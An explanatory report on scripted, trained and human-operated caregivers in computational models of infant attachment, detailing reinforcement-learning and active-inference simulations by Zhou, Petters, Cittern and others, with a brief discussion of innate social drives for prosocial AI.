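# Scripted, trained and human-operated caregivers for simulated infant agents

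## What a caregiver has to provide for a simulated infant

An infant agent is a learning program, a simulated body or a robot that starts with little skill and depends on a caregiver for part of its experience. Psychologists build infant agents to test theories about how children come to rely on their parents, because no one can assign a human baby to a neglectful mother for an experiment. Roboticists and AI researchers build them hoping that a machine might learn skills, language and an understanding of other people roughly as a child does. In both cases, someone or something has to act as the parent, but Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) point out in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* that simulators commonly leave the infant alone in its world.

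The caregiver, if there is one, may be scripted, trained or human-operated. A scripted caregiver follows rules or fixed probabilities written by the researcher. Zhou, Doyle and colleagues (2025) use a very simple one in *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning*. Their infant agent moves along a row of ten cells while the caregiver stays in cell 0. At each step, the version they call inconsistent has a 10 percent chance of offering comfort and otherwise ignores the infant.

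A trained caregiver gets its responses from learning or simulated evolution. Suppose a caregiver could move and earned a reward whenever the infant's distress ended. At first it would wander at random. After enough rounds, it would probably go to the infant when the infant was distressed, even though nobody had programmed it to. The habit might also have odd features that a programmer wouldn't have chosen.

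A human-operated caregiver is one that a person plays live, either through an avatar in a virtual room or in the same room as a robot. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivators of attachment under active inference* (Cittern, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) describes robots that explore a new place until an internal measure of arousal climbs too high. The robots then seek comfort from a human attachment figure and resume exploring once their arousal has dropped.

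Care can also be replayed from recordings of human care, which the infant agent receives but cannot affect. Vaculinova and Hoffmann recorded an actor in a motion-capture suit holding and stroking a newborn-sized doll for up to 40 seconds at a time, then used the recordings to drive a simulated mother. The simulated infant lies passively in her arms, and its body shifts under its own weight and her touch.

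### How an infant agent learns from care

Many infant agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to prefer those that bring reward. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In the ten-cell world of Zhou and colleagues, the state consists of the infant's cell, whether it is happy or distressed, and how long any distress has lasted. The infant can step left, step right or stay. While it is happy, it receives more reward the further it is from the caregiver, but the risk of meeting a hazard that causes distress also rises with distance. The penalty for distress grows the longer it lasts, up to a cap at 30 steps. In cell 0, comfort gives a distressed infant a reward of 1, and punishment gives it a reward of −1.

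The agent keeps a table with one value, Q(s, a), for each pair of state s and action a. The value is its running estimate of all the reward that will follow, and the agent corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate η sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.99, so relief a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as relief now. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value but occasionally picks one at random. Training runs for 10,000 rounds of 500 steps, and by the end the values in the table reflect what the hazards and the caregiver did to this particular infant.

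Some agents also generate their own reward, called intrinsic reward, for instance when something is new or hard to predict. According to *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023), a caregiver who responds to the infant gives a curious agent frequent intrinsic reward in surroundings that otherwise offer little of it. The infant agent in that simulation probably first sees a ball move because the caregiver moved it.

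### Attachment and the Strange Situation

Attachment is a lasting tendency to seek a particular caregiver when distressed and to explore from near that caregiver. The psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that natural selection had given children a predisposition to form this bond. Hunger, pain or a threat prompts the child to seek closeness, and the child's approach prompts the adult to give care. A reliable caregiver becomes a secure base, which the child leaves to explore and returns to when things go wrong. From many such episodes the child builds what Bowlby called an internal working model, a set of expectations about what the caregiver will do. Gagliardi (2022), in *Human attachment as a multi-dimensional control system*, therefore separates the innate motivation to attach from the information the child acquires in doing so.

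The standard measurement is the Strange Situation, a laboratory test for infants of about one year. The infant spends eight three-minute episodes in an unfamiliar room, either alone, with the caregiver or with a stranger, and observers classify how it reacts when the caregiver leaves and returns. The shares in the table come from *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), a meta-analysis of 20,720 infant–parent pairs.

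| Pattern | While the caregiver is away | When the caregiver returns | Caregiving that tends to go with it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure | Distress | Seeks closeness, calms quickly, goes back to exploring | Sensitive | 51.6% |
| Avoidant | Keeps exploring, shows little distress | Ignores the caregiver or turns away | Rejecting, emotionally distant | 14.7% |
| Ambivalent (also "resistant" or "anxious") | Distress, little exploring | Seeks closeness but resists soothing | Inconsistent | 10.2% |
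| Disorganised | No coherent strategy | Contradictory acts, such as approach and then sharp avoidance; signs of fear | Frightening, frightened or abusive | 23.5% |

Avoidant infants are probably distressed during the test even though they look calm. Several studies that Cittern and colleagues review found raised heart rate and cortisol, a stress hormone, in these infants. A program that wanders far from its caregiver may look avoidant on a plot of its positions even if nothing in it corresponds to distress.

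Disorganised infants pose a different difficulty for modellers. Secure, avoidant and ambivalent behaviour each make sense as a strategy adapted to a certain kind of parent, and an agent that maximises reward can be expected to find strategies like these. A disorganised infant either has no such strategy or cannot carry one through. The usual explanation is that it fears the person it would run to for safety.

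The caregiving column lists associations. Psychologists still argue about how much the infant's temperament contributes, and one way to study this is with a model in which the researcher sets both the parent and the temperament by hand.

### Active, prompt and contingent

Contingency is the degree to which what the caregiver does depends on what the infant has just done. *Parental Antecedents of Locus of Control of Reinforcement* puts it as a pair of conditions: if the child does X, Y follows, and if the child does not do X, Y does not follow. The second condition is the one that gets forgotten. A simple measure takes in both:

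contingency = P(response, given that the infant acted) − P(response, given that it did not)

A caregiver's contingency is the proportion of windows with a coo in which she speaks, minus the proportion of windows without one in which she speaks. Suppose an hour is divided into 360 ten-second windows and the infant coos in 60 of them. A talkative caregiver who speaks in 180 windows without regard to the infant would speak in 30 of the 60 with a coo and 150 of the 300 without. Her contingency is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the infant can learn nothing from her about what cooing does, although she speaks in almost three times as many windows as a quieter caregiver who speaks in 48 with a coo and 15 without. The quieter caregiver's contingency is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

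An observer who only counted answered coos would have credited the caregiver with answering half of them. Researchers therefore correct for how often the caregiver acts anyway, as Keller and colleagues did in work on three-month-olds that *Human turn-taking development* reviews. If the caregiver spoke every twenty seconds regardless of what the infant did, she would be perfectly consistent, but her contingency would be zero.

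In human pairs, infant and caregiver each respond to the other. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes second-by-second coding of video in which four-month-olds and their mothers followed each other's changes in facial expression, voice and gaze.

In *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication*, Murray, De Pascalis and colleagues (2016) filmed mothers who had been invited to engage socially with their babies, aged one to nine weeks. The mothers responded to only 20 to 33 percent of the babies' behaviours, and these responses made up 9 to 15 percent of what the mothers did. A scripted caregiver that answers every signal is far more responsive than that. The overall rate of response did not predict how socially expressive the babies became, but the form of the response did. Babies whose mothers more often mirrored their expressions, or greeted them with a smile,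 showed more social behaviour two weeks later. The study is observational and concerns smiles and coos, not attachment. Many simulated caregivers have a single "respond" action with an adjustable probability, and these results suggest that how the caregiver responds may matter more than how often.

Contiguity is how soon the response follows the infant's act. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* cites research in which mothers in 11 countries most often replied within two seconds of the end of the child's utterance. A response can be contiguous or contingent without being both. A parent who answers every coo a minute late is only contingent, and the talkative caregiver will often speak within a second of a coo by accident. *Less is More* (2025) discusses an experiment on a robot learning language from a caregiver, in which both properties proved central.

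Responsiveness is how reliably and promptly the caregiver answers the infant's signals. Sensitivity means noticing those signals, interpreting them correctly, and answering them both appropriately and promptly. A parent who offers milk within ten seconds of every cry is highly responsive, but not very sensitive if the baby is crying from cold. Cittern and colleagues report that a broad body of research has found sensitivity to be a strong predictor of secure attachment. Gagliardi uses the terms somewhat differently. In his account, an emotionally unconnected ("insensitive") caregiver produces avoidance, and a physically unavailable ("unresponsive") one produces ambivalence. In the ten-cell world, comfort has only one form and always works on a distressed infant within reach, so there is little for a caregiver to misread.

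Researchers test whether contingency itself makes a difference by using a yoked control, a second learner that receives the same amount of caregiver behaviour as the first but not in response to its own acts. With the quieter caregiver above, the experimenter would record when each of the 63 utterances occurred and play them to a second infant at the same times. The second infant hears as much speech, with the same spacing, but the speech does not respond to its coos. If only the first infant comes to coo more, the amount of speech cannot be the reason. *An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation* recounts that human eight-month-olds babble more, and more maturely, when social feedback follows their own sounds than when it does not.

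Yoking is simple to program but easy to get wrong. The comforting caregiver of Zhou and colleagues offers comfort at every step, but the comfort works only when the infant is in cell 0 and distressed. Replaying that caregiver's actions to a second infant would therefore change nothing. A properly yoked infant would have to receive the relief itself at the moments when the first infant got it.

Replayed care puts every infant agent in something like the yoked condition. *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face* reports that human babies aged six to twelve weeks become confused and upset when experimenters play back their mother's earlier behaviour over a video link, and happily engage again once the live mother returns.

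### Innate drives and life experience

The choice of caregiver also matters to people who hope to give an AI human-like social instincts. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, summarizes the idea in a formula he calls somewhat oversimplified: appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience yield an AI with prosocial goals and values. By social instincts he means the kind of circuitry that makes most people feel compassion for a friend, not a learned concept of altruism. Researchers would have to work out how that circuitry operates in the human brain and build a version of it into the AI, preferably without the parts behind spite and picking fights. This report calls such instincts innate drives, meaning sources of reward or distress that a designer or evolution builds into the learner.

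Byrnes argues that loving care would not be enough without the right innate drives. People have occasionally raised a wolf or a chimpanzee in a human family from birth, with all the affection and firm boundaries of a child's upbringing, and the stories often end in terrible injuries. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's older argument that a child answers kind parents with kindness because natural selection built that conditional response into children, and that a program will not have it unless someone designs it. The animal stories are anecdotes, but they are enough to show that a good upbringing can fail when the learner's innate make-up is wrong. They do not show which drives would be right, or how much upbringing a learner with those drives would need.

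Byrnes is tentative about what kind of upbringing an AI would need. He accepts that childhood has lasting effects, since people who grow up in very different cultures end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. He also expects an AI that keeps learning to be reshaped by the world it later acts in. He thinks a loving human family would probably work if the AI had the right drives. He doubts that it is necessary, partly because live interaction with people would slow training down, and suspects that most social learning could come from watching people, with interaction as a helpful extra. If he is right, recorded care is more promising than the babies' distress at the video link suggests.

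### Strategy, expectation and drive

A caregiver might shape three things in an infant agent, and the word "attachment" gets used for all of them.

A learned strategy is a way of behaving that the agent acquired because it served its innate drives with the caregiver it had. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, infants with a punishing caregiver and little ability to calm themselves learn to stay away from cell 0 when distressed. Their table of values has entries for place, mood and duration of distress, but none for who the caregiver is, so they do not represent caregivers as good or bad. If a kind caregiver were put in cell 0, such an infant would keep its distance until it had returned by chance often enough to correct those values.

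An infant that has expectations about people in general has learned more than one that can only predict its own caregiver. Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?*, contrast a baby who has learned that screaming predicts relief with one who understands care as a relationship in which a larger, more capable person looks after a smaller one. They argue that human infants are closer to the latter before they can talk. Johnson, Dweck and colleagues (2010), in *At the intersection of social and cognitive development*, showed infants abstract animations of a "caregiver" and a "child" and measured what surprised them. Securely attached infants expected the child to seek comfort and the caregiver to give it. Ambivalent infants expected the child to seek comfort and the caregiver to withhold it, and avoidant infants expected the child not to seek it. The infants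 had no history with these shapes, so their expectations extended beyond their own parents. It is less certain that their parents' care produced those expectations, because nobody assigned the infants to their caregivers, and Thomas and colleagues say that the contribution of the infants' own experience is unknown.

Natural selection has probably shaped people's innate drives, and *Value Internalization* (2024) makes this point about both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. In most simulations, the designer sets the infant's innate drives before the caregiver does anything, and the caregiver's behavior doesn't change them.

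Claims that attachment "emerged" in a simulation should therefore be checked carefully. *Does Infantile Attachment Require Intrinsic Reward?* (Zhou, Cross and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated infants that had a built-in reward for staying close to the caregiver with infants that had none, and found attachment-like behaviour in both groups. This is good evidence that an agent can behave as if it had a special drive for closeness without having one. But the infants without that drive still received rewards from the caregiver and the environment, and a programmer had decided what counted as rewarding, so only a strategy for earning those rewards emerged. To show that an infant had formed an expectation about others, an experimenter would have to introduce it after training to a new caregiver it could tell apart from the old one, or let it watch two strangers. To show that care can shape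 a drive, the experimenter would have to let the drive change, for example by having simulated evolution set it over many generations of infants and parents.

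## Caregivers with fixed habits in simple attachment models

Computer models of attachment go back at least to 1975, when Bischof put a simulated infant and caregiver into a nearly empty two-dimensional world. According to *The Attachment Control System and Computational Modeling* (Petters, 2019), the infant either headed for the caregiver or wandered at random. How readily it switched depended on the familiarity of its surroundings, which the researcher set by hand. Later models kept this conflict between safety and exploration but let the infant learn from how its caregiver treated it.

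### A safe distance learned from experience

Dean Petters, a cognitive scientist, built one such model in 2006. Its infant and caregiver agents move about and exchange signals ranging from smiles to cries. The infant can distinguish toys it has played with from new ones, and its home from a strange room. A simulated stranger can join them, as in the Strange Situation.

Five behaviour systems compete for control of the infant. One drives it to explore objects, one to interact with other agents, one to get away from unfamiliar things, one to seek food and close contact, and one to return to a caregiver who is too far away or out of sight. Each system raises or lowers the activation of its own goal. An unfamiliar toy nearby suddenly raises the activation of the exploration goal, while a long period without contact slowly raises that of the goal of finding the caregiver. In the simpler version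 of the model, the goal with the highest activation controls all movement and signalling. In a second version, a deliberative subsystem reasons about the likely results of pursuing the winning goal, and can stop or redirect the infant.

In Petters's *A New Direction for Attachment Modelling*, the caregiver influences the infant through a single number, the safe-range, which is how far away the caregiver can be before the infant starts to become anxious. The infant learns its safe-range from all its earlier episodes of attachment anxiety, during a training stage at home before the simulated Strange Situation. Prompt and sensitive responses from the caregiver widen the safe-range, while slow or insensitive ones narrow it. An infant with a narrow safe-range becomes anxious more often and takes longer to calm down when the caregiver returns.

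Petters reports different patterns of results depending on which episodes the infant learned from. In some runs the infant judged its caregiver by the response to every social bid, and in others only by the response to serious attachment anxiety. For example, an infant that learns from every bid might come to trust a caregiver who is fun to play with but slow in an emergency, while an infant that learns only from emergencies would not trust the same caregiver.

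Infants can also diverge when they learn in the same way. In these simulations, each response depends on what happened a moment before, and Petters describes positive feedback that drives an infant-caregiver pair from its starting point towards either very secure or very insecure interaction. Some models are sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. Their developmental paths also contain saddle points, which attract a system from some directions and repel it in others, so two pairs can approach a saddle point along nearly the same path and then diverge.

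A made-up example shows how a caregiver whose rule never changes could end up with either a secure or an insecure infant, depending on the infant's starting safe-range. Suppose that an infant with a safe-range of R metres calls 60/R times an hour, and that a busy caregiver takes as many seconds to answer each call as there are calls in the hour. The infant widens its safe-range when answers take less than 12 seconds and narrows it when they take more. The tipping point is 5 metres, where the infant calls 12 times an hour, waits 12 seconds and stays as it is. An infant that starts at 6 metres calls 10 times and waits 10 seconds, so it grows bolder, calls less and gets even quicker answers. One that starts at 4 metres calls 15 times, waits 15 seconds and gets steadily more anxious.

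Petters describes the divergence in words and gives no critical value like the 5 metres here. A mathematical growth model by van Geert, in which the mother's behaviour changes along with the infant's attachment, gives a similar result. Its end states fall into several separate clusters, and attachment depends on sensitive responsiveness in a strongly non-linear way. Van Geert calls the model's notion of attachment extremely impoverished, so the model supports little more than the possibility of tipping points. If real pairs behave like this, though, an insecure infant is weak evidence of a bad caregiver.

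The runaway feedback loop requires a caregiver who reacts to the infant. Petters contrasts these simulations with neural networks that learn about relationships from a list of separate examples. In such networks, early learning persists if later experience is inconsistent, and is gradually replaced if later experience is consistent. But the network's response to one example doesn't affect the next example, so the loop can't arise.

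A safe-range merges every kind of episode into one value, so the infant cannot expect comfort in one situation and neglect in another. Petters has therefore begun to extend the model with memories of individual episodes, including what was in view and which other goals were active. The extended model is meant to reproduce behaviours from the attachment Q-set, a list of 90 descriptions of how young children behave at home. Petters judged 20 of them feasible to simulate, 35 to need a far more sophisticated agent, and 35 to be filler with no bearing on attachment. Simulations of three were complete, including one of a child who keeps crying, or even gets angry, after the mother has left.

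The Q-set is in one respect a harder test than the Strange Situation. How much an infant cries in the laboratory does not predict how much it cries at home, so a model that fits only the laboratory behaviour may be wrong about everything else. The Q-set work still covers only ordinary childhoods. *Attachment Modelling* (Petters and Beaudoin, 2017) also reports simulations of normal behaviour over the first year and leaves dysfunctional patterns to future work.

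### Ten cells and three caregivers

Zhou and colleagues instead simplified the model, removing the toys, the stranger, the second dimension and all competing goals except exploring and getting comfort. Their model is a row of ten cells. Throughout a simulation, the caregiver in cell 0 either comforts at every step, punishes at every step, or follows the inconsistent policy with its 10 percent chance of comfort.

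Two rules govern the infant's mood. Here x is the infant's cell, h(x) is the chance of meeting a hazard there, and p is the chance that a distressed infant calms down by itself in one step:

P(happy → distressed) = 1 if x = 0 and the caregiver punishes; otherwise h(x)

P(distressed → happy) = 1 if x = 0 and the caregiver comforts; otherwise p

The reward has an environmental and a social part:

R = α R_env + (1 − α) R_social

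R_env = β E(x) if the infant is happy, and (1 − β) D(d) if it has been distressed for d steps

The social part is 1 when the infant receives comfort in cell 0 and −1 when it receives punishment there. The weight α sets how much the infant's surroundings count relative to the caregiver's treatment, and β sets how much exploring counts relative to avoiding distress. Together, α, β and p make up the infant's temperament.

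The remaining functions fix the shape of the world:

E(x) ∝ x + e^(0.4x)

h(x) ∝ x + e^(0.4x)

−D(d) ∝ d + e^(0.2d)

Zhou and colleagues scale each curve so that its largest value is 1. The reward for exploring and the risk of a hazard therefore follow the same curve. Both are about 0.05 in cell 1, 0.27 in cell 5 and 1 in cell 9, where a happy infant is certain to become distressed. The penalty for distress rises slowly at first and then steeply. It is 4 percent of its maximum after 10 steps and 17 percent after 20.

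The infant learns by the Q-learning rule given earlier, with a learning rate that falls from 0.2 to 0.01 over training. The share of its moves that are random drops steadily from 100 percent to 5 percent over the first 8,000 of the 10,000 rounds, then stays there. The caregiver does not learn and, unlike the caregiver in the model by Cittern and colleagues, has no signals that could mislead the infant.

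### The wait for comfort

Take a distressed infant that has reached cell 0 and found the inconsistent caregiver there. At each step, the caregiver comforts it with probability 0.1. In the other 90 percent of cases the infant may still calm itself, with probability p. The chance of calming in any one step is therefore

0.1 + 0.9p

and the expected wait is 1 divided by this number. Away from the caregiver, the expected wait is 1/p.

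| | Poor self-soother (p = 0.02) | Good self-soother (p = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of calming per step, alone | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Expected wait, alone | 50 steps | 5 steps |
| Chance of calming per step, beside the inconsistent caregiver | 0.118 | 0.28 |
| Expected wait, beside the inconsistent caregiver | about 8.5 steps | about 3.6 steps |

Even a caregiver who ignores the infant nine times out of ten shortens distress by more than 40 steps for a poor self-soother, but by less than 1.5 steps for a good one, not counting the walk home. From cell 5 that walk takes five steps, and the infant may calm down on the way. Including the walk, going home reduces the poor self-soother's expected distress from 50 steps to about 12.5. The good self-soother's falls from 5 to about 4.5, and the infant then has to walk back out to resume exploring.

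The steep penalty widens the gap. After 30 steps, when the penalty is highest, a poor self-soother has a 55 percent chance of still being distressed if it is alone and about a 2 percent chance if it is with the inconsistent caregiver. For a good self-soother, the chance is about 0.1 percent even when alone. The type of caregiver therefore makes much difference only for infants that are poor at calming themselves.

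The same functions also explain how far an infant should wander. Because exploration reward and hazard follow the same curve, an infant can expect to earn exactly one unit of exploration reward, before weighting, between becoming happy and meeting its next hazard. In cell 1 it earns 0.05 a step for about 18 steps, and in cell 5 it earns 0.27 a step for fewer than four. Going further out shortens the cycle of exploration and distress without increasing this total, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty from a spell of distress is smaller than the one unit earned before it.

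If exploration and distress are weighted equally and the discount on later rewards is ignored, an infant that waits out its distress alone loses about 0.1 units when p is 0.2 and about 30 units when p is 0.02. The gain from exploring and the loss from distress balance at a p of roughly 0.1. Infants above that point should go far out despite the hazards. Those below it should stay close to home, unless someone there can shorten their distress. An infant with a comforting caregiver can go a moderate distance, but each extra cell lengthens the walk back.

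### Clusters and overlaps

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues held α and β at 0.5 and combined the three caregivers with nine values of p between 0.02 and 0.2. They ran each of the 27 resulting parameter sets with ten random seeds, for 270 simulated infants. They then plotted each infant's average cell while happy against its average cell while distressed, with both averages taken across 200 rounds at the end of training.

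The infants' behaviour divided at a p of about 0.09, close to the balance point in the sum above. Below that value, the caregiver made a large difference to how they behaved. Infants with a comforting caregiver, which Zhou and colleagues call secure, went out to explore and came back when distressed. Infants with the inconsistent caregiver did much the same but spent longer beside the caregiver waiting for comfort, so their average position while distressed was closer to cell 0. Zhou and colleagues call this group insecure anxious, the ambivalent pattern of the Strange Situation. Infants with a punishing caregiver, the avoidant group, kept well away from it when distressed. They also explored cautiously when happy, since any hazard could mean a long spell of distress with no relief. While distressed they wandered, perhaps because the penalty was the same in every cell they were willing to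 occupy.

Above 0.09, the infants mostly stayed between cells 5 and 9, regardless of their mood or who was in cell 0. They explored, met a hazard, waited to calm down and carried on. Zhou and colleagues could not match this group to any traditional attachment style. A punishing caregiver had little effect on these infants because they rarely met it.

The clusters also overlap. Around an average of cell 3.5 in both moods, infants with comforting caregivers are mixed with infants with inconsistent ones. In two regions further out, infants with all three kinds of caregiver occur together. In any of these regions, an observer who knew only an infant's average positions could not work out how its caregiver had treated it, even though the simulated world has only ten cells and two varying parameters. A psychologist watching a real child can observe far richer behaviour, but must also separate many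 more possible causes.

The learned policies of secure and anxious infants are even harder to tell apart than their positions. Zhou and colleagues drew arrows showing the best action in each state for sample infants, and the arrows looked similar for both kinds. Both go home when distressed and leave when happy. The anxious infant spends longer at home because the caregiver keeps it waiting, and it need not have learned a different policy. It also calms down as soon as it is comforted, so the model does not capture the way real ambivalent infants resist soothing.

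The second experiment varied temperament more widely, combining three values each of α and β (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) with two values of p (0.02 and 0.2) and the three caregivers. Each of the 54 parameter sets was again run with ten seeds. Raising β, which gives exploration more weight and distress less, sent most infants further from the caregiver in both moods. Poor self-soothers with an inconsistent caregiver and a β of 0.2 formed a new cluster. They stayed close to cell 0 all the time because no exploration reward was worth the risk of distress. Zhou and colleagues link this to the theory that fearful infants stay near a caregiver because they are so easily upset. The new cluster arguably resembles ambivalent children more closely than the cluster labelled ambivalent does, since such children explore little.

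Changing α had no large or consistent effect on where the infants went. This was surprising because some temperament theorists hold that a child who gets less out of social contact will be more avoidant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that environmental rewards dominate the infants' decisions, and the reward values support this. With both weights at 0.5, a poor self-soother loses 7 or 8 points of reward, before discounting, for each spell of distress it waits out alone, while being comforted earns it half a point. The infant goes home to end the distress, and the bonus for being comforted adds little. For infants that never visit cell 0, changing α multiplies every reward they get by the same number, so the best policy stays the same.

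The paper concludes that caregiving and temperament both contribute to attachment. In its model, p determines whether the caregiver has any effect, and the caregiver then largely determines which of the three traditional patterns a dependent infant shows. How this result applies to children depends on whether their ability to calm themselves is a fixed trait, as p is in the model, or is partly learned from being comforted.

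### An earlier version that failed to produce anxious infants

An earlier version of the model had no anxious group. *Simulating Infant's Decision Tradeoffs Between Attachment and Exploration Using Reinforcement Learning Models* (Zhou, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) used the same ten cells, but its inconsistent caregiver comforted the infant half the time and every infant had a p of 0.04. The penalty for distress was a flat 0.3 per step, however long the distress lasted. Infants with the inconsistent caregiver behaved almost exactly like those with the comforting one, and both groups earned about 150 points of reward a round.

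The researchers took this as a sign that an unreliable caregiver could not by itself explain the anxious pattern. They wondered whether temperament also played a part, or whether anxious infants might have some intrinsic reward for seeking out inconsistency. A simpler explanation is that the caregiver's unreliability harmed the infant too little to require adaptation. If a caregiver comforts half the time, an infant with a p of 0.04 has a 52 percent chance of calming in each step, so the expected wait is about two steps, compared with one for a perfectly reliable caregiver. *Simulating Infants' Attachment*, a published abstract on a grid-world model of the same kind, describes varying the infant's temperament as well as the caregiver's behaviour. By the 2025 version, the unreliable caregiver was much less reliable and distress was much worse for the infant.

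### Did attachment emerge?

Zhou and colleagues write that clusters corresponding to the classic attachment styles emerge from their model. As with the infants that had no built-in reward for closeness, the model produced a strategy for earning rewards chosen by a programmer. If comfort neither ended distress nor earned a reward, the infant would have no reason to return to cell 0.

The simulated infants had to discover their strategy, since no rule specified how far to go, when to turn back, or that an infant good at soothing itself can disregard a punishing caregiver. Their behaviour shows that ordinary reward-seeking under different conditions can produce some of the differences between attachment styles, but not that it does so in children.

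A stricter test would be whether the infant is attached to anyone in particular. *Strange Carers*, a commentary by Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt on robots as carers for children, distinguishes the attachment bond from security within it. Security is the expectation that the caregiver will be available and responsive. The hallmarks of a bond include preferring the attachment figure to other people, especially in danger; treating that figure as an individual whom others cannot simply replace; using the figure as a secure base; and grieving when the figure is lost.

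The dependent infants of Zhou and colleagues use cell 0 as a secure base, and their learned values reflect how cell 0 has treated them. But their world has only one caregiver, so they cannot prefer it to another, and they could not tell it from a substitute anyway. Although the Strange Situation inspired the model, the caregiver never leaves its cell, so the only separations are ones the infant causes. Petters's infants come somewhat closer to the Strange Situation, since they can lose sight of a moving caregiver and can meet a stranger.

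Zhou and colleagues make a reasonable case for using such simple models. Writing a model down forces a theorist to say exactly what "sensitive" or "irritable" means. The researcher can set the parent's behavior and the infant's temperament by hand, and can look directly at the strategy each infant has learned. Scripts also make the repetition practical, since no person could play the caregiver through the 1.35 billion steps of the first experiment.

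They also report that many other combinations of linear and exponential curves gave a similar variety of behaviour in preliminary runs, which suggests the exact formulas matter little. They add that their search was not exhaustive and that other choices could lead to different conclusions. The results for avoidant infants, for example, differed between versions. In the 2024 version, infants with a punishing caregiver settled on average around cell 7 or 8, further out than any of the others, and spent most of their time distressed. In the 2025 version, the poor self-soothers with a punishing caregiver were timid and took few risks.

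The penalty accounts for the difference. In the earlier version, an infant could expect to gain about 10 points between hazards and lose about 7.5 while waiting to calm down, so going far out was worthwhile even though it meant being distressed much of the time. In the later version, the penalty grew with every step and became far too large for this to be worthwhile. The caregiver was equally harsh in both versions, and the authors considered the infant avoidant in both.

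## A caregiver whose signals mislead the infant

The caregivers in Zhou and colleagues' ten-cell world did not signal what they were about to do. Human parents usually do, through face and voice, but their signals can mislead. A mother may call her baby over in a warm voice and then turn away when it arrives. Cittern and colleagues simulated caregivers who behaved this way and found that false invitations changed the infant's behaviour in ways that unreliable comfort alone did not.

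### Seeking, half-seeking and staying away

Their model builds on a game that mathematicians developed at a problem-solving workshop and described in *Mathematical Models of Mother/Child Attachment* (Buono, Chau and colleagues, 2006). The game represents the moment in the Strange Situation when the mother returns to the room. The anxious child can go to her, stay away or approach in a guarded way. The mathematicians based the guarded option on video footage of an ambivalent child who asked to be picked up but held a hand between herself and her mother. The mother attends to the child with probability q and otherwise ignores her.

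The payoffs below are the ones Cittern and colleagues used in their main simulations. A positive number means that the infant's stress falls.

| Infant's choice | Caregiver attends | Caregiver ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seek | 2 | −2 |
| Guarded seek | 0.75 | −0.9 |
| Avoid | 0 | 0 |

Buono and colleagues showed that guarded seeking is the best choice for some value of q only if it keeps a larger share of the comfort than of the hurt. Otherwise, the child does better by choosing at random between seeking and avoiding. In the table, guarded seeking keeps 37.5 percent of the comfort and 45 percent of the hurt. An infant that cared only about its average comfort would therefore never choose it, and would seek if q was above 0.5 and avoid if q was below 0.5. Cittern and colleagues nevertheless got ambivalent infants from these payoffs, because their infants also act to gain information.

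The workshop also produced a two-player version, in which the mother chooses too. The child either goes to her or stays away. If it goes, being comforted adds 1 to its payoff and being ignored subtracts s. The mother shares the child's relief or hurt, but attending reduces her own payoff by c. For many values of c and s, the game has two stable equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing course alone. In one, the child goes and the mother attends, as in a secure pair. In the other, the child stays away and the mother ignores it, as in an avoidant pair. In a third equilibrium, both act at random, with the child going with probability c/(1 + s) and the mother attending with probability s/(1 + s). Buono and colleagues thought this one resembled an ambivalent relationship. They declined to guess how a real pair would reach any of the three, since they had no data on how mothers and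 children adjust their strategies.

Cittern and colleagues kept the one-player version. Their caregiver attends with a fixed probability whatever the infant does, and only the infant learns.

### Staying calm and finding out

Active inference is a theory of the brain in which an agent uses a model to predict its sensations and acts to make them match its predictions. The model represents preferences as expectations. The simulated infant expects its stress to be low, so high stress surprises it, and it can remove the surprise by going to someone who calms it. The infant minimises a quantity called free energy, which is an upper limit on this surprise.

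The infant also acts to reduce its uncertainty. When it compares possible actions, it adds two terms:

value of an action = expected comfort + expected information

The information concerns hidden states, which the infant cannot observe directly. Here they combine the infant's own choice with whether the caregiver is attending or ignoring. The infant feels only the change in its own stress. If it approaches, fully or guardedly, that change reveals what the caregiver is doing. If it stays away, its stress doesn't change in either case and it learns nothing. For a single exchange, the expected information from approaching is

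H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

This peaks at 0.69 when the caregiver is equally likely to attend or not, and falls to zero when the caregiver is completely predictable. For an infant that already knows q, adding it to the average comfort from the payoff table gives the values below.

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort from seeking | −1.60 | −0.40 | 1.60 |
| Comfort from guarded seeking | −0.74 | −0.24 | 0.59 |
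| Information from either | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Total for seeking | −1.27 | 0.27 | 1.93 |
| Total for guarded seeking | −0.41 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Total for avoiding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An infant that sought only comfort would stay away from the caregiver who attends 40 percent of the time. Approaching also provides information about the caregiver, which makes it worthwhile. Guarded seeking provides that information with a smaller loss, so ambivalence in this simulation is an efficient way to keep track of a parent who might help.

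The sum covers one exchange and the simulated infant plans over four, but the full simulations gave the same pattern. Cittern and colleagues first tried 45 sets of payoffs, each with nine values of q. Many sets produced all three organised patterns, and the team used one of those sets for the rest of the work. Infants that knew their caregiver's q sought comfort consistently as q approached 0.9, sought it guardedly when q was between 0.3 and 0.4, and avoided the caregiver as q approached 0.1.

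In the next simulations, the infant had to learn what its caregiver was like, as real infants do. It kept a running count of which state followed which, starting with even counts, as if the caregiver attended half the time. This starting belief made every infant seek comfort at first. Each infant went through 500 episodes of four exchanges, and Cittern and colleagues averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

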